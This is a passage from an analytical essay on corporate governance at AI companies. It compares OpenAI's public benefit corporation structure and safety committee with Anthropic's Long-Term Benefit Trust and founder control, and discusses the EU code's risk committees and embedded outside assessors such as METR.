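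One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode did not test how the board would handle a dangerous product. It does show that independent directors who are willing and legally entitled to act can still fail because the people who run the company refuse to go along. Investors could not remove these directors, but the directors also had no shareholders, regulator or other constituency to back them against the staff.

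In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, set conditions on the change. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

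The rule on safety gives public-interest directors a clearer goal than a duty to balance everyone's interests would, which partly meets the objection that they lack one. The attorneys general must also get advance notice of major changes in governance, so elected officials can now object. But there is little separation between the two boards. The conditions required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange even that. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company at the time of the reorganisation, so halting a release could cost the charity a lot of money.

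Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October filing to sell shares to the public, describes a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust's special shares let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders control a separate company with 50.1% of the general votes, so they control the other seats. Ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, which exempts it from the exchange's rule that a majority of directors must be independent.

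The trust looks stronger against outside investors than against managers, whom independent directors are supposed to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, although the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Anthropic's employees would have votes, whereas OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reports that the trust agreement is not public and that, before the share sale, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. Three of the remaining six directors were the trust's choices and three were not, and the chief executive could break a tie.

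Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust advise the board and managers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes their right to advance notice of certain key actions. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which could take longer than the release. In 2026 the trust recruited Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than one specialising in AI safety. That may be a weakness if the trustees need to understand a technical warning.

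The EU code leaves most of these choices to the company. It calls for a board committee, or another suitable independent body, to oversee the largest risks, and for a senior executive who does not run the risky business to monitor them. The Dodd-Frank rules required a similar arrangement at American banks, where mandatory committees and chief risk officers did not measurably reduce risk.

The outside assessors address a different weakness, the directors' dependence on managers for information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR and three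 other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

Assessors have less power than bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss and whose findings a regulator can act on. AI company assessors need the company's continued consent and can only report. Even so, publishing their findings would make it harder for directors to claim that nobody had told them of a danger, and would give trustees or a safety committee information that managers did not write.
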